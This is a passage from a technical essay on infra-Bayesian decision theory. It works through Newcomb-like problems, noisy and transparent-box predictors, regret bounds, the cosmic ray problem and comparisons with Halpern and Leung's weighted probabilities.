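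Appel and Kosoy had to change the definition of distance between measures to make this consistent. Two measures with almost identical weights now count as far apart if one allows an early history ending in Nirvana and the other rules it out. They proved that every acausal hypothesis has an equivalent form with surmeasures, and that removing Nirvana from that form recovers the original hypothesis.

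This solution depends on giving contradictions an infinite reward. If the reward is only 1, a probability of 0<sup>+</sup> adds nothing to the expected reward and the tie returns. An event with probability 0<sup>+</sup> and an impossible event also both have zero weight in the data, so an agent can't learn from experience which label is correct, and the modeller has to supply it. Appel later wrote that combining an infinite reward with ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 had made the 2020 theory needlessly ugly, and discarded those constructions in the reformulation.

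### Whether the agent ought to succeed

In a later discussion, Kosoy leaned towards the view that we should not expect an agent to succeed at problems that aren't pseudocausal. Updateless decision theory can require an agent to stick to its policy even after it observes something its hypothesis rules out completely. But a learning agent has to drop a hypothesis after such an observation and act on the others.

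For example, suppose an agent expects to take both boxes whatever it sees and believes that Omega is perfect, so its beliefs rule out a full box. If it sees one, it has reason to conclude that it was wrong about Omega, and if the contents have nothing to do with its policy, taking both boxes gains it an extra $1,000. But an Omega that foresees this reasoning leaves the box empty, so the agent ends up with $1,000 even though each step looks sensible to a learner.

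Kosoy argued that failing a decision problem counts against an agent only if the problem is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier given the example of a problem that rewards agents for choosing the alphabetically first option. Such a problem favours agents that choose alphabetically, but it doesn't show that other agents are irrational. Kosoy proposed that fairness should include pseudocausality, because an agent cannot learn a problem that lacks it.

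A critic in the same discussion replied that a good learning agent should solve these problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy said that there was "probably a literal impossibility theorem" against this but offered no proof, so the case for excluding these problems is incomplete. One could also object that an updateless agent handles them easily once it knows Omega's rule. Kosoy's argument is stronger if the agent must learn the rule from experience, because the decisive part of the rule concerns a box that a two-boxer never sees.

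Kosoy then qualified the proposal after a correction from Marcus Ogren. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory that describes the world without giving the agent a special place in it, needs a different fairness condition. Kosoy expects an agent based on that theory to one-box in a simple repeated version of the problem, where the box is full only for one-boxers. The agent could still depart from updateless decision theory in more complicated cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent sees a green or red light, presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's game. Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing at least one of the buttons. The light, however, is always red. An updateless agent plans to one-box on green, sees red and takes both boxes, including the full one. A physicalist agent might two-box on green as well, because a green light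 would lead it to revise all its assumptions about the world. Omega would then leave the box empty.

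## Transparent boxes with a fallible predictor: noise, repetition and learning

The tie with transparent boxes arises because the agent can never expose a false prediction by a perfect Omega. If Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent that would leave the $1,000 behind gets a chance to prove the prediction wrong. How much this helps depends on the utility assigned to a contradiction and on how many rounds the agent plays.

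### A single round with a 1% error rate

Gelb adds noise to the version where the box is full only for one-boxers. Omega still always fills the box for an agent that would take only that box when it is full. If Omega expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million, it now fills the box with probability ε. Always two-boxing then earns 1,000 + 1,000,000ε dollars on average, so one-boxing on a full box is better if ε is below 0.999.

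Suppose ε is 0.01. The table gives each policy's worst case over the four hard-coded predictions, first with a contradiction worth 1 (the same as $1,001,000) and then with one worth infinitely much.

| Agent's policy | Worst case, contradiction worth 1 | Worst case, contradiction infinitely good | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $10,010 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
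| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $10,010 | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

With the infinite reward used in the 2020 posts, the agent one-boxes at once for any ε above zero, because any chance of a contradiction has infinite value. Murphy therefore has to pick a prediction that the agent has no chance of contradicting, and for both one-boxing policies every such prediction leads to a full box.

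With the reward capped at 1, as in Gelb's model, the tie remains. Murphy again predicts "always two-box". In 99% of cases the box is empty, and both tied policies collect $1,000. In the other 1% the box is full, the two-boxer takes $1,001,000, and the one-boxer reaches a contradiction, which counts as the same amount.

The tie is exact only because the scale stops at $1,001,000. If it went up to $2,002,000, a contradiction would be worth that much. "One-box if full, two-box if empty" would then have a worst case of $21,010, compared with $11,000 for "always two-box". The agent would choose correctly but still value a game worth $1,000,000 at $21,010. To get the value right too, a contradiction would have to be worth about $100 million, the prize divided by ε.

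### Why repetition breaks the tie

When the agent plays n rounds, Gelb scores a policy by its average loss over all of them, and missing weight counts as zero loss for the whole history. A contradiction in round 7 therefore also erases the losses of the first six rounds.

Suppose an agent plays two rounds with ε = 0.01 and follows the policy "one-box if full, two-box if empty". If Murphy predicts "always two-box" both times, the agent finds two empty boxes with probability 0.99² = 0.9801 and earns 0.001 per round. Otherwise it sees a full box at least once and one-boxes, which contradicts the prediction and is worth 1 per round. Its value is 0.0199 + 0.9801 × 0.001, or about 0.021. "Always two-box" never contradicts that prediction, so its value stays at 0.011 for any number of rounds.

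In a longer game, Murphy can mix false predictions with correct ones. If k of the n rounds have a false prediction, all of them go unexposed with probability (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. The agent then loses nearly the whole prize in a fraction k/n of the rounds, so Murphy gains about

k(1 − ε)<sup>k</sup> / n.

As the number of false predictions k increases, they do more damage if they survive but are less likely to survive. The gain is greatest when k is near 1/ε, where it is about 1/(eεn), with e ≈ 2.718. For ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the greatest gain is about 0.037, at about 100 false predictions.

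Gelb proves what happens in the limit but gives no figures for games of a particular length. Applying the model to ε = 0.01 gives the following values, which also include the small loss in rounds with a correct prediction:

| Rounds | False predictions in the worst case | Value of "one-box if full, two-box if empty" | Value of "always two-box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
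| 10 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.011 |
| 100 | about 100 | 0.634 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | about 98 | 0.963 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | about 90 | 0.996 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.011 |

At 1,000 rounds, the agent values the one-boxing policy at about $964,000 per round, while its true value is $1,000,000. Beyond roughly 98,900 rounds, Murphy does best by predicting correctly every time. Even a correctly predicted round leaves the agent $1,000 short of the maximum, and over that many rounds, the risk that a false prediction erases all these small losses outweighs anything Murphy could gain from it.

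This result depends on a contradiction affecting more than the round in which it occurs. If a contradiction gave reward 1 only in that round, each round would be a copy of the single-round game and the tie would remain. An alternative that Appel and Kosoy mentioned in 2020 gives reward 1 from the contradiction onwards but keeps earlier losses. Murphy can then gain up to about 1/(εn), and the policy's value over 1,000 rounds is about 0.90, still far above that of two-boxing.

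Repetition also largely corrects the undervaluation in counterfactual mugging when the coin lands heads only 1% of the time. In a single round, the agent values the game at $100 instead of $9,899. Over 1,000 rounds, the same calculation gives about $9,600 per round.

The number of rounds has to be large compared with 1/ε. If Omega errs once in a million rounds and the game lasts 1,000, Murphy can predict falsely in every round with a 99.9% chance of never being exposed. The policy of one-boxing when the box is full is then worth about $2,000 per round, and always two-boxing about $1,000. One-boxing correctly ranks higher, but a modest weight on some other hypothesis could reverse the ranking, as it did when Omega was perfect.

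### Mistakes that come from the agent

Appel and Kosoy's 2020 posts describe another source of noise, deliberate exploration by the agent. The agent knows its intended policy, but in each round a coin may make it do the opposite. Omega predicts both the intention and the coin's outcome. When the coin makes the agent explore, Omega also reverses what it would normally do with the box.

Suppose the agent intends to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty, but Omega has falsely predicted that it intends to two-box in both cases. Normally Omega leaves the box empty and the agent two-boxes as predicted, so nothing exposes the error. When the coin calls for exploration, the agent does the opposite of what it intends, so Omega fills the box and expects the agent to one-box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box, so it two-boxes instead, which contradicts the prediction.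 With a 1% exploration rate, the agent has a 1% chance of exposing the error.

Exploration costs the agent money, whereas Omega's mistakes in Gelb's version cost a one-boxer nothing. If Omega predicts correctly and the agent explores 1% of the time, the agent finds a full box in 99% of rounds. When it explores, it finds an empty box and takes only that one, so its average payoff is $990,000. It gives up an average of $10,000 per round to make its hypothesis pseudocausal. This also requires Omega to foresee the coin flip. The exploring learner in the opaque-box game ended up two-boxing because Omega knew how often it explored but not when.

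### Gelb's convergence theorem

Gelb proves that repetition works for every pseudocausal problem. The theorem concerns endless play with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, where a reward t rounds ahead counts γ<sup>t</sup> times as much as one now. Let V<sub>problem</sub>(γ) be the best expected reward in the real problem and V<sub>model</sub>(γ) the best worst-case value in the model with hard-coded predictions. If the problem is pseudocausal, then

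V<sub>problem</sub>(γ) − V<sub>model</sub>(γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the model in this limit also becomes optimal for the problem.

Murphy can always predict correctly, so a policy's value in the model is never higher than its true expected reward. The proof must then show that false predictions can't make the model's best value much lower than the problem's best value.

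Let π* be the optimal policy that the definition of pseudocausality provides. If a prediction makes π* do worse than its true expected reward, π* must have some chance of contradicting it. Otherwise the predicted policy would be a worse policy whose outcomes are all compatible with π*, which pseudocausality forbids. Let s be the greatest probability, among these harmful predictions, that π* does not contradict the prediction in a round. Because a round has finitely many possible predictions, s is less than 1.

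Now suppose Murphy makes harmful predictions in m rounds. The expected loss is at most s<sup>m</sup>, because any contradiction erases everything. It is also at most

1 − γ<sup>m</sup> + γ<sup>m</sup>L*,

where L* is the optimal policy's true loss per round. This bound assumes that Murphy spoils the first m rounds completely, since discounting gives those the most weight. If m is large, the first bound is small. If m is small compared with 1/(1 − γ), the second is close to L*. As γ approaches 1, every m falls under one bound or the other, so Murphy's advantage disappears.

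In the noisy transparent problem with ε = 0.01, s is 0.99. The two bounds together limit the expected loss to about 0.165 when γ is 0.999 and about 0.034 when γ is 0.9999. The true loss is 0.001. With a perfect Omega, s would be 1 and the first bound would never fall, so the argument fails for the same problem that the model can't handle.

The second part of the theorem follows from the same inequality. A policy's true expected reward lies between its value in the model and the best possible value in the problem, so if the value in the model approaches the best possible value, the true expected reward must too.

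### How far ahead Omega can look

Gelb's Omega predicts one round at a time. The 2020 theory allows predictions about later rounds, subject to the continuity condition that rules out strong influence from the very distant future. The condition requires that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the set of measures the belief function assigns to it. Appel and Kosoy define the distance between two policies as γ<sup>t</sup>, where t is the first time they differ.

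This is why Omega may look 100 rounds ahead but can't make the first box depend on whether the agent one-boxes forever. The policies "one-box for T rounds, then two-box" come arbitrarily close to "always one-box" as T grows, but the first box would be empty for each of them and full for "always one-box".

Without the condition, an agent can lack a best policy. Suppose Omega pays $1,000,000 today to any agent that will pay back $1,000 on some future day. If the agent discounts the future, repaying a day later is always better, but an agent that never repays gets nothing, so no policy is best.

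When one hypothesis contains several policy-dependent environments, a single limit on long-range influence must cover all of them. The hypothesis "Omega looks some finite number of rounds ahead" does not meet this requirement, because it includes lookaheads of every length. The agent can instead treat each length as a separate hypothesis and give each some weight in its prior.

Gelb's theorem doesn't cover an Omega with a 100-round lookahead. In Gelb's definition, the game consists of separate episodes, and Omega responds only to the agent's policy within the current episode. Making each episode longer doesn't solve this, because the lookahead still extends into the next episode near the end of each one.

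### Learning that Omega is there

So far the agent has had the right model from the start. A learning agent instead has a class of hypotheses and has to do well whichever is true. Appel and Kosoy's 2020 posts define the regret of a policy on a hypothesis as the best worst-case value available under that hypothesis minus the policy's worst-case value. A class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, has regret that shrinks to zero on every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1.

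Some classes are not learnable. In the heaven-and-hell example, the first move determines the outcome, so no policy can do well in both environments. But Appel and Kosoy prove that if a class is learnable, an infra-Bayesian agent learns it by following an optimal policy for any prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each describes only part of the world. If Omega is real, the noisy-predictor hypothesis is true, and so is the bare hypothesis that the box may be full or empty in any round. The bare hypothesis guarantees a two-boxer $1,000 per round. Over a long game, the noisy-predictor hypothesis guarantees a one-boxer nearly $1,000,000 per round on average. An agent with low regret on both must earn close to the larger amount. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) states this as a general property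 of its framework: an agent with low regret on every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

If the hypothesis class contains only the bare hypothesis, with no predictors, an agent can two-box forever with no regret, even though Omega would have paid it $1,000,000 per round for one-boxing.

Suppose instead that the class contains the noisy predictor and the hypothesis that a coin fills the box 1% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. Under both, a habitual two-boxer sees a full box in about one round in 100. To tell them apart, it has to adopt the policy of one-boxing on a full box for a while. If the coin hypothesis is true, this costs an average of 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 per round. If Omega is real, the box is full whenever Omega predicts correctly.

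Three trial rounds are not enough for a worst-case guarantee. Murphy could make three false predictions with a 97% chance of not being exposed. After three empty boxes, the agent would return to two-boxing, and Murphy could predict that correctly in every later round. The agent's worst-case value would be only about 0.04.

A trial of 1,000 rounds costs $10,000 under the coin hypothesis. Suppose the agent returns to two-boxing only if it finds the box empty at least half the time. To mislead it, Murphy would need 500 false predictions, and the probability that none of them is exposed is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. If the agent uses longer trials in longer games, its regret under both hypotheses shrinks to zero, so this class is learnable. The agent needs a long trial only for a guarantee against Murphy, since an Omega that predicts correctly would reveal itself in the first round.

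### Learners that value single actions

Standard reinforcement learning has more trouble with predictors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study agents that estimate a value for each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Rewards and the next state can depend on both the agent's action and its policy, meaning its probabilities of choosing each action.

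The theorem that such agents can converge only to ratifiable policies also applies to the noisy transparent problem. Whether the agent sees a full box or an empty one, it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever its policy. If the agent keeps trying both actions and its policy converges, it therefore ends up always two-boxing. With ε = 0.01, it earns $11,000 per round when it could have had $1,000,000.

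Bell and colleagues also prove a weaker condition for agents that may stop exploring, which requires only that all the actions the agent still takes have equal value. Any deterministic policy satisfies this condition. An agent could therefore settle on one-boxing if it stopped trying two-boxing early enough, but the method does not guide it toward one-boxing.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. In Bell and colleagues' version, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. An agent that mostly takes the action with the higher estimated value never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. An infra-Bayesian agent has no private randomness, so it would need a coin in the environment to randomize. Appel and Kosoy classify the version in which the agent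 can pay for a random coin as pseudocausal.

In computer experiments on a variant where one city is less deadly, agents that chose each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its estimated value usually found the best mixture if they reduced the randomness slowly. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, Bell and colleagues saw the agents' behaviour keep cycling and conjecture that it never converges.

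Bell and colleagues still expect practical methods to build on this kind of learner, because most real situations depend on the agent's policy only in part. Their example is a self-driving car that tests careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving does well in the test. Once the car always drives carefully and other drivers know it, they cut it off more often. To correct for this, the learner must evaluate policies instead of actions. They cite earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies converge to the best policy they consider, so infra-Bayesianism is not the only way to avoid the failure.

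### What the regret bounds cover

Gelb's theorem describes optimal policies for a model the agent already has, and the 2020 result on learning doesn't bound how long learning takes. Later papers give such bounds for bandit problems, the kind of repeated game that Kosoy and Pathak study, in which the learner's options are called "arms". *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an algorithm with a regret bound for certain classes of hypotheses similar to linear bandits.

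The 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy generalizes this to any class of models that assign a credal set to each action. It introduces a measure of how hard a class is to learn, based on the trade-off between earning reward and gathering information. If this measure shrinks fast enough as the models become harder to tell apart, and the learner can estimate the outcomes well enough, average regret falls to zero as a negative power of the number of rounds.

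These papers compare the learner with the best worst-case value of a true hypothesis. Adversarial learning usually compares it with the best action in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy reject that benchmark because it can require regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. It is also a poor benchmark for Newcomb's problem. With the contents of the boxes held fixed, two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more in every round, so a successful one-boxer's regret per round never shrinks.

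None of the worked regret bounds involves a predictor. Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to linear bandits and to episodes in which the agent moves between a finite number of states. In these episodes, an adversary chooses each transition from a credal set that depends on the current state and action, and no transition depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere. The models also have no contradiction outcome. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* likewise gives the known regret bounds in the part on decision processes with credal sets, before Gelb introduces contradictions and predictors.

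The general framework can still represent some predictors, because an "action" can be a complete policy for an episode. With transparent boxes, the learner would have four actions, one for each policy, and a model could map "one-box if full, two-box if empty" directly to a full box and $1,000,000. This works even for a perfect Omega and needs no hard-coded predictions. But the learner chooses its policy at random in each round, so Omega has to foresee the result of that random choice. If Omega knows only the probabilities, the payoff doesn't depend only on the chosen policy, so the model is false.

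Treating policies as separate actions is practical only when there are few of them. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits already achieves regret of about the square root of the product of the number of arms and the number of rounds. This bound is adequate for four policies but useless for the 2<sup>1023</sup> policies of a ten-step round.

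Their own efficient algorithm handles infinitely many arms, but it relies on the set of arms and the set of outcomes each being a ball in Euclidean space. They prove that the problem becomes computationally hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list such as "full" and "empty". Their paper mentions an opponent who can predict the learner only as a reason to study hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. An efficient learner for long games against a predictor would need a compact class of hypotheses about how the predictor responds to policies, and none of these papers provides one.

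## The cosmic ray problem, and whether the modeller supplies the answer

Every calculation so far began with a hypothesis that the modeller had already written down for the agent. Appel's 2021 reformulation includes a small problem in which the agent's choice depends on how the modeller writes the hypothesis. This raises a general doubt about whether the agent finds the right answers or the modeller supplies them.

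### One story, three sets of beliefs

An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for a reward of 0.5. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray hits the agent and flips its choice. The ray also corrupts the agent's later decisions, so the reward is then 0 whichever way it goes. The agent is 99.9% sure it will go left.

Appel regards this as a strong argument against evidential decision theory. An evidential agent believes it will almost certainly go left, so it would treat going right as strong evidence of a cosmic ray and expects a reward near 0 from doing so. It therefore goes left every time, which keeps its belief accurate. A causal decision theorist goes right, because choosing right doesn't cause cosmic rays.

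The infra-Bayesian agent scores each action by updating on taking it, much as it updated on its own policy in Newcomb's problem. The part of a distribution in which the agent takes the action keeps its weight and its rewards, and the rest counts as 1. Appel tries three sets of beliefs. "One forecast" is a single distribution, with probability 0.999 that the agent goes left safely and 0.001 that a ray sends it right. "Right brings the ray" contains two distributions, one in which the agent certainly goes left safely and one in which it certainly goes right because of a ray. "Free choice, rare rays" has one distribution for each intention, and in both a ray reverses the intention with probability 0.001.

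| Beliefs | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 | Right |
| Right brings the ray | Smaller of 0.4 and 1 = 0.4 | Smaller of 1 and 0 = 0 | Left |
| Free choice, rare rays | Smaller of 0.4006 and 0.999 = 0.4006 | Smaller of 0.999 and 0.5005 = 0.5005 | Right |

With one forecast, the agent goes right for a bad reason. Its score of 0.999 comes entirely from having thought that it would go left, not from the reward of 0.5. If going right really brings the ray, going left is correct. With free choice and rare rays, the agent goes right because 0.5 is more than 0.4.

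These last scores are still slightly too high. Intending to go left earns 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.3996, and intending to go right earns 0.4995. Each score is 0.001 higher because the agent updates on the action it takes, so the case where a ray flips its choice counts as a contradiction worth 1 when it should count as 0. This error doesn't change the agent's choice here, but it can in other cases. Suppose rays strike 30% of the time when the agent intends to go right and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Intending to go right then earns only 0.35, but its score is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, so the agent wrongly goes right. If it updates on its intention instead, the scores are 0.35 for right and 0.3996 for left, and it goes left. Similarly, the ordinary errors of the 99% accurate Omega must not count as contradictions.

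### Why a single forecast backfires

Suppose a single distribution gives an action probability p, and the expected reward if the agent takes it is r. After the update, the action's score is

pr + (1 − p) = 1 − p(1 − r).

For any r below 1, an action's score rises as p falls, reaching 1 if the agent was certain not to take it. In the one-forecast version of the problem, the agent goes right whenever it gave that action a probability below 0.375, even though it is certain that going right means a ray and a reward of 0.

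Other decision theories contain something similar. An agent using modal decision theory looks for proofs about what each action would lead to. If it proves that it won't take an action, anything follows from the assumption that it does, including the highest possible reward, so it takes the action. Another theory uses logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Its agents take every action with some small probability so that they can always calculate what to expect from it. Both theories treat an action specially only when it is impossible or extremely improbable. Appel notes that the infra-Bayesian effect seems to occur over a much wider range of probabilities.

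Such a wide range could be dangerous. Appel's example is an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to holding back, which gives a reward of 0.9, and 0.01 to launching, which gives a reward of 0. Holding back scores 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.901 and launching scores 0.99, so it launches.

Appel's remedy is to make the agent wholly uncertain about its own action, as in Newcomb's problem, by including for each action a distribution in which the agent certainly takes it. Holding back then scores 0.9 and launching scores 0. A modest range of probabilities is not enough. If the agent puts its chance of going right between 0.1 and 0.3, and believes that going right means a cosmic ray has struck, then going right scores at least 0.7 while going left scores 0.46.

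Appel argues that this uncertainty is appropriate as well as convenient. An agent can look at its own forecast, compute a little more and then do something else. It therefore behaves like an adversary with more computing power than went into the forecast, and sets of distributions are meant for such cases.

### What the modeller has to decide

"Right brings the ray" and "free choice, rare rays" both follow Appel's advice, yet they lead to opposite actions. Leaving the action uncertain removes the distortion, but the modeller still has to specify whether the ray depends on the agent's decision, and after that only arithmetic remains. A critic can say the same about Newcomb's problem, where the modeller specifies that a full box goes with one-boxing.

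Every decision theory needs such an input. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would have more fun if she didn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. The textbook presents evidential and causal decision theorists as disagreeing about which kind of independence matters, with each side accusing the other of the student's mistake. An infra-Bayesian modeller also has to take a position on this when specifying which outcomes can go with which policies.

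The modeller can leave the question open by including both hypotheses. If "right brings the ray" has weight w and "free choice, rare rays" has weight 1 − w, the agent goes right when w is below about 0.2. If a ray removed only one round's reward, the agent could also test the hypotheses by going right. In Appel's version the ray corrupts later decisions, so if going right does bring the ray, trying it once ruins the agent. The agent must then decide from the prior, which the modeller supplies.

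Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised a deeper version of the problem in the comments on the 2020 introduction. Kosoy had given an example with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1. The agent's set contains one measure with weight 3 on outcome 0 and another with weight 1 on outcome 1. The agent has $0.50 and can bet at even odds. If it bets x on outcome 1, its score is the smaller of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x, so its best bet is $0.25, which gives a score of 0.75. Kosoy thought that with an ordinary credal set and these odds, betting everything or nothing would always be optimal.

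Shah asked what aspect of reality makes the weight 3. The procedure looked to Shah like finding a set to rationalize a certain behaviour, when one should start from the facts and see what behaviour they imply. Kosoy answered that using a credal set means claiming that the true distribution is in it, whereas a more general set gives a guarantee that varies with the true distribution. We can calculate this guarantee in Gelb's version, where distributions can belong to a set to some degree. If a policy's worst-case loss is V and a distribution belongs to the set to degree d, the policy's expected loss under that distribution is at most V/d. With V = 0.2, the expected reward is at least 0.8 if d is 1 and at least 0.6 if d is 0.5. If d is 0.2, the guarantee is empty because the bound on the loss is 1.

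This gives the sets a definite meaning, which answers the charge that they only redescribe behaviour, but it doesn't give a modeller a way to find the right degree for a real situation. Shah ended by saying that they agreed on the mathematics and that it might be best to leave the philosophy alone for a while.

### Ruling out wrong predictions

A critic can object that the modeller seems to supply the answer to Newcomb's problem by declaring wrong predictions impossible. That leaves only two cases to compare, and of course one-boxing wins. The wording of the 2020 introduction invites this complaint, since Diffractor and Vanessa say they "impose a rule" giving high or infinite reward to an agent that violates the prediction.

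Part of the reply, as before, is that the problem itself stipulates a perfect predictor. A better reply is that the same recipe leads to one-boxing, refusing the blackmailer and paying the mugger, without being adjusted to get the answer the modeller wants. It also gives a bad answer when both boxes are transparent and the large box is full only for one-boxers, because it ties a policy worth $1,000,000 with one worth $1,000. A modeller who chose the encoding to get the desired result would not have chosen this one.

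So the recipe doesn't contain the answers, but it does need Omega's rule as an input. Filan questioned how well the framework uses that rule. In a comment after the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that the failure with transparent boxes shows that the framework focuses on which actions look good across a probability distribution, when the agent should ask what logically causes a program like itself to succeed.

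Filan's alternative resembles functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the function that both it and the predictor compute. Functional decision theory one-boxes in both transparent versions where one-boxing earns more. Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that it is defined well enough to run as code in a learning agent.

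Kosoy disagreed that the agent looks only at statistics. The hypotheses have the same structure as the problems they describe, so the number of observations needed to learn one should depend on how complex the problem is. Pure trial and error, with no model of the predictor, would need many more observations. But Kosoy granted there was some truth in Filan's remark, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn and can't be "a god-given system of logical relationships".

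If an agent can learn Omega's rule from experience, the modeller does not have to supply it, and the objection is much weaker. This is only partly established, because none of the worked regret bounds involves a predictor and Kosoy's claim about the number of observations is an expectation, not a theorem.

### The best-case mirror

Shah also asked why the agent should use the worst case at all. Kosoy confirmed that the optimistic agent described earlier, which ranks policies by their best case and treats contradictions as terrible, also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Appel thought Shah was proposing to treat contradictions as terrible while keeping the worst case, which would make all policies look equally bad, but Shah meant to change both.

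The exchange didn't go on to other problems, but we can reuse the earlier tables by replacing each contradiction with 0 and taking the highest entry in each row:

| Problem | Worst case, contradiction worth 1 | Best case, contradiction worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Tie |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays | Tie |
| Transparent boxes, full only for one-boxers | Tie between $1,000,000 and $1,000 | One-boxes on a full box |
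| Transparent boxes, empty only for two-boxers | Earns $1,001,000 | Tie between $1,001,000 and $1,000 |

The ties in XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging come from the reward scale. Losing $1,000,000 to termites is already worth 0, so replacing it with a contradiction is no punishment. If a contradiction is worth −1, the best-case agent refuses the blackmailer, because refusing is worth 0.99 and paying is worth 0.98901. It also pays the mugger, because paying is worth 0.5 and refusing is worth 0.0099.

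Changing the value of a contradiction doesn't help with transparent boxes, because some false predictions can never be exposed. When the box is full only for one-boxers, those predictions make the agent poorer. They lower its worst case but not its best case, so the best-case agent gets this version right. When the box is empty only for two-boxers, the unexposed predictions make the agent richer. An agent that always takes both boxes can hope that Omega has wrongly predicted that, on seeing an empty box, the agent would take only that box. The agent would then find a full box, take both and never reveal the error. Its best case is therefore $1,001,000, although it really gets $1,000.

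Each rule handles one of the transparent versions and fails the other, and they agree on the remaining problems once the punishment is large enough, so neither has an advantage as an account of how to deal with predictors. Shah was right that these problems do not force anyone to use the worst case.

Kosoy defended using the worst case on other grounds. When the agent's hypotheses form a learnable class, the worst case gives a long-run guarantee under whichever hypothesis is true. The best case gives no similar guarantee. A best-case agent can keep taking both boxes, find one of them empty every time and still give its policy the highest possible score.

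Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem. Suppose we have a list of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected reward for every possible environment, and we want a policy that meets the strictest one it can. Under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to maximizing worst-case value for some infra-Bayesian hypothesis. That is a good reason to use the worst case if one wants guarantees. Someone who doesn't want them, or thinks they require giving up too much, can accept the theorem and still prefer another rule.

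### Missing probability

A commenter under Gelb's post noticed that the theory isn't always pessimistic. Gelb's measures can sum to less than 1, and the missing probability counts as zero loss. The commenter had used similar objects in their own research, but treated them as lower bounds on probabilities. On that reading, the missing probability could belong to any outcome, so a cautious agent assumes the worst.

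In the earlier example, the measure puts weight 0.6 on receiving $1,000,000 and 0.3 on receiving $1,000, with 0.1 missing. Gelb's calculation gives an expected reward of about 0.70. If the missing 0.1 instead goes to the worst outcome, with a reward of 0, the expected reward is about 0.60.

The pessimistic reading is sensible when probability is missing because the agent doesn't know where to put it. In the predictor problems, probability is missing because the agent has contradicted the prediction, and all three basic results fail under the pessimistic reading. Both policies score 0 in Newcomb's problem. In XOR blackmail, paying scores 0.98901 and refusing scores 0, so the agent pays. In counterfactual mugging, paying scores 0.005 and refusing scores 0.0099, so the agent refuses. The agent can't work out which reading to use from the number 0.1 alone. It depends on what the modeller means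 by missing probability, which Gelb defines as the probability of a contradiction.

### Halpern and Leung's weighted probabilities

The same commenter pointed out that Gelb's measures match an older idea from Halpern and Leung (2013). *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* attaches a weight between 0 and 1 to every distribution in a set. Multiplying a distribution by its weight gives one of Gelb's measures, and summing the measure gives back the weight. The commenter asked whether the two decision rules were also the same.

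They are not, because Halpern and Leung use regret. Here an act's regret is how far it falls short of the best available act in the same state of the world. The learning results used a different benchmark, the best worst-case value of a hypothesis. In Halpern and Leung's main example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes or pay 4,999 to open the container and check.

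| | One broken | Ten broken | Lowest utility | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

A robot that maximizes its lowest utility goes back, and one that minimizes its greatest regret checks. A passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has probability 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Updating each distribution separately doesn't help, because one still assigns probability 1 to one broken cupcake and the other to ten. Halpern and Leung therefore also update the weights in proportion to these likelihoods, which gives weight 1 to one broken cupcake and about 0.39 to ten.

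The greatest weighted regret is now about 3,855 for continuing, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. Gelb's rule for missing probability gives a different result. If we convert the utilities to losses between 0 and 1 and apply the same weights, the greatest weighted loss is 0.39 for continuing, 0.5 for going back and 0.29 for checking, so the robot checks. (A full infra-Bayesian update would also include what the robot would have earned after a different report.)

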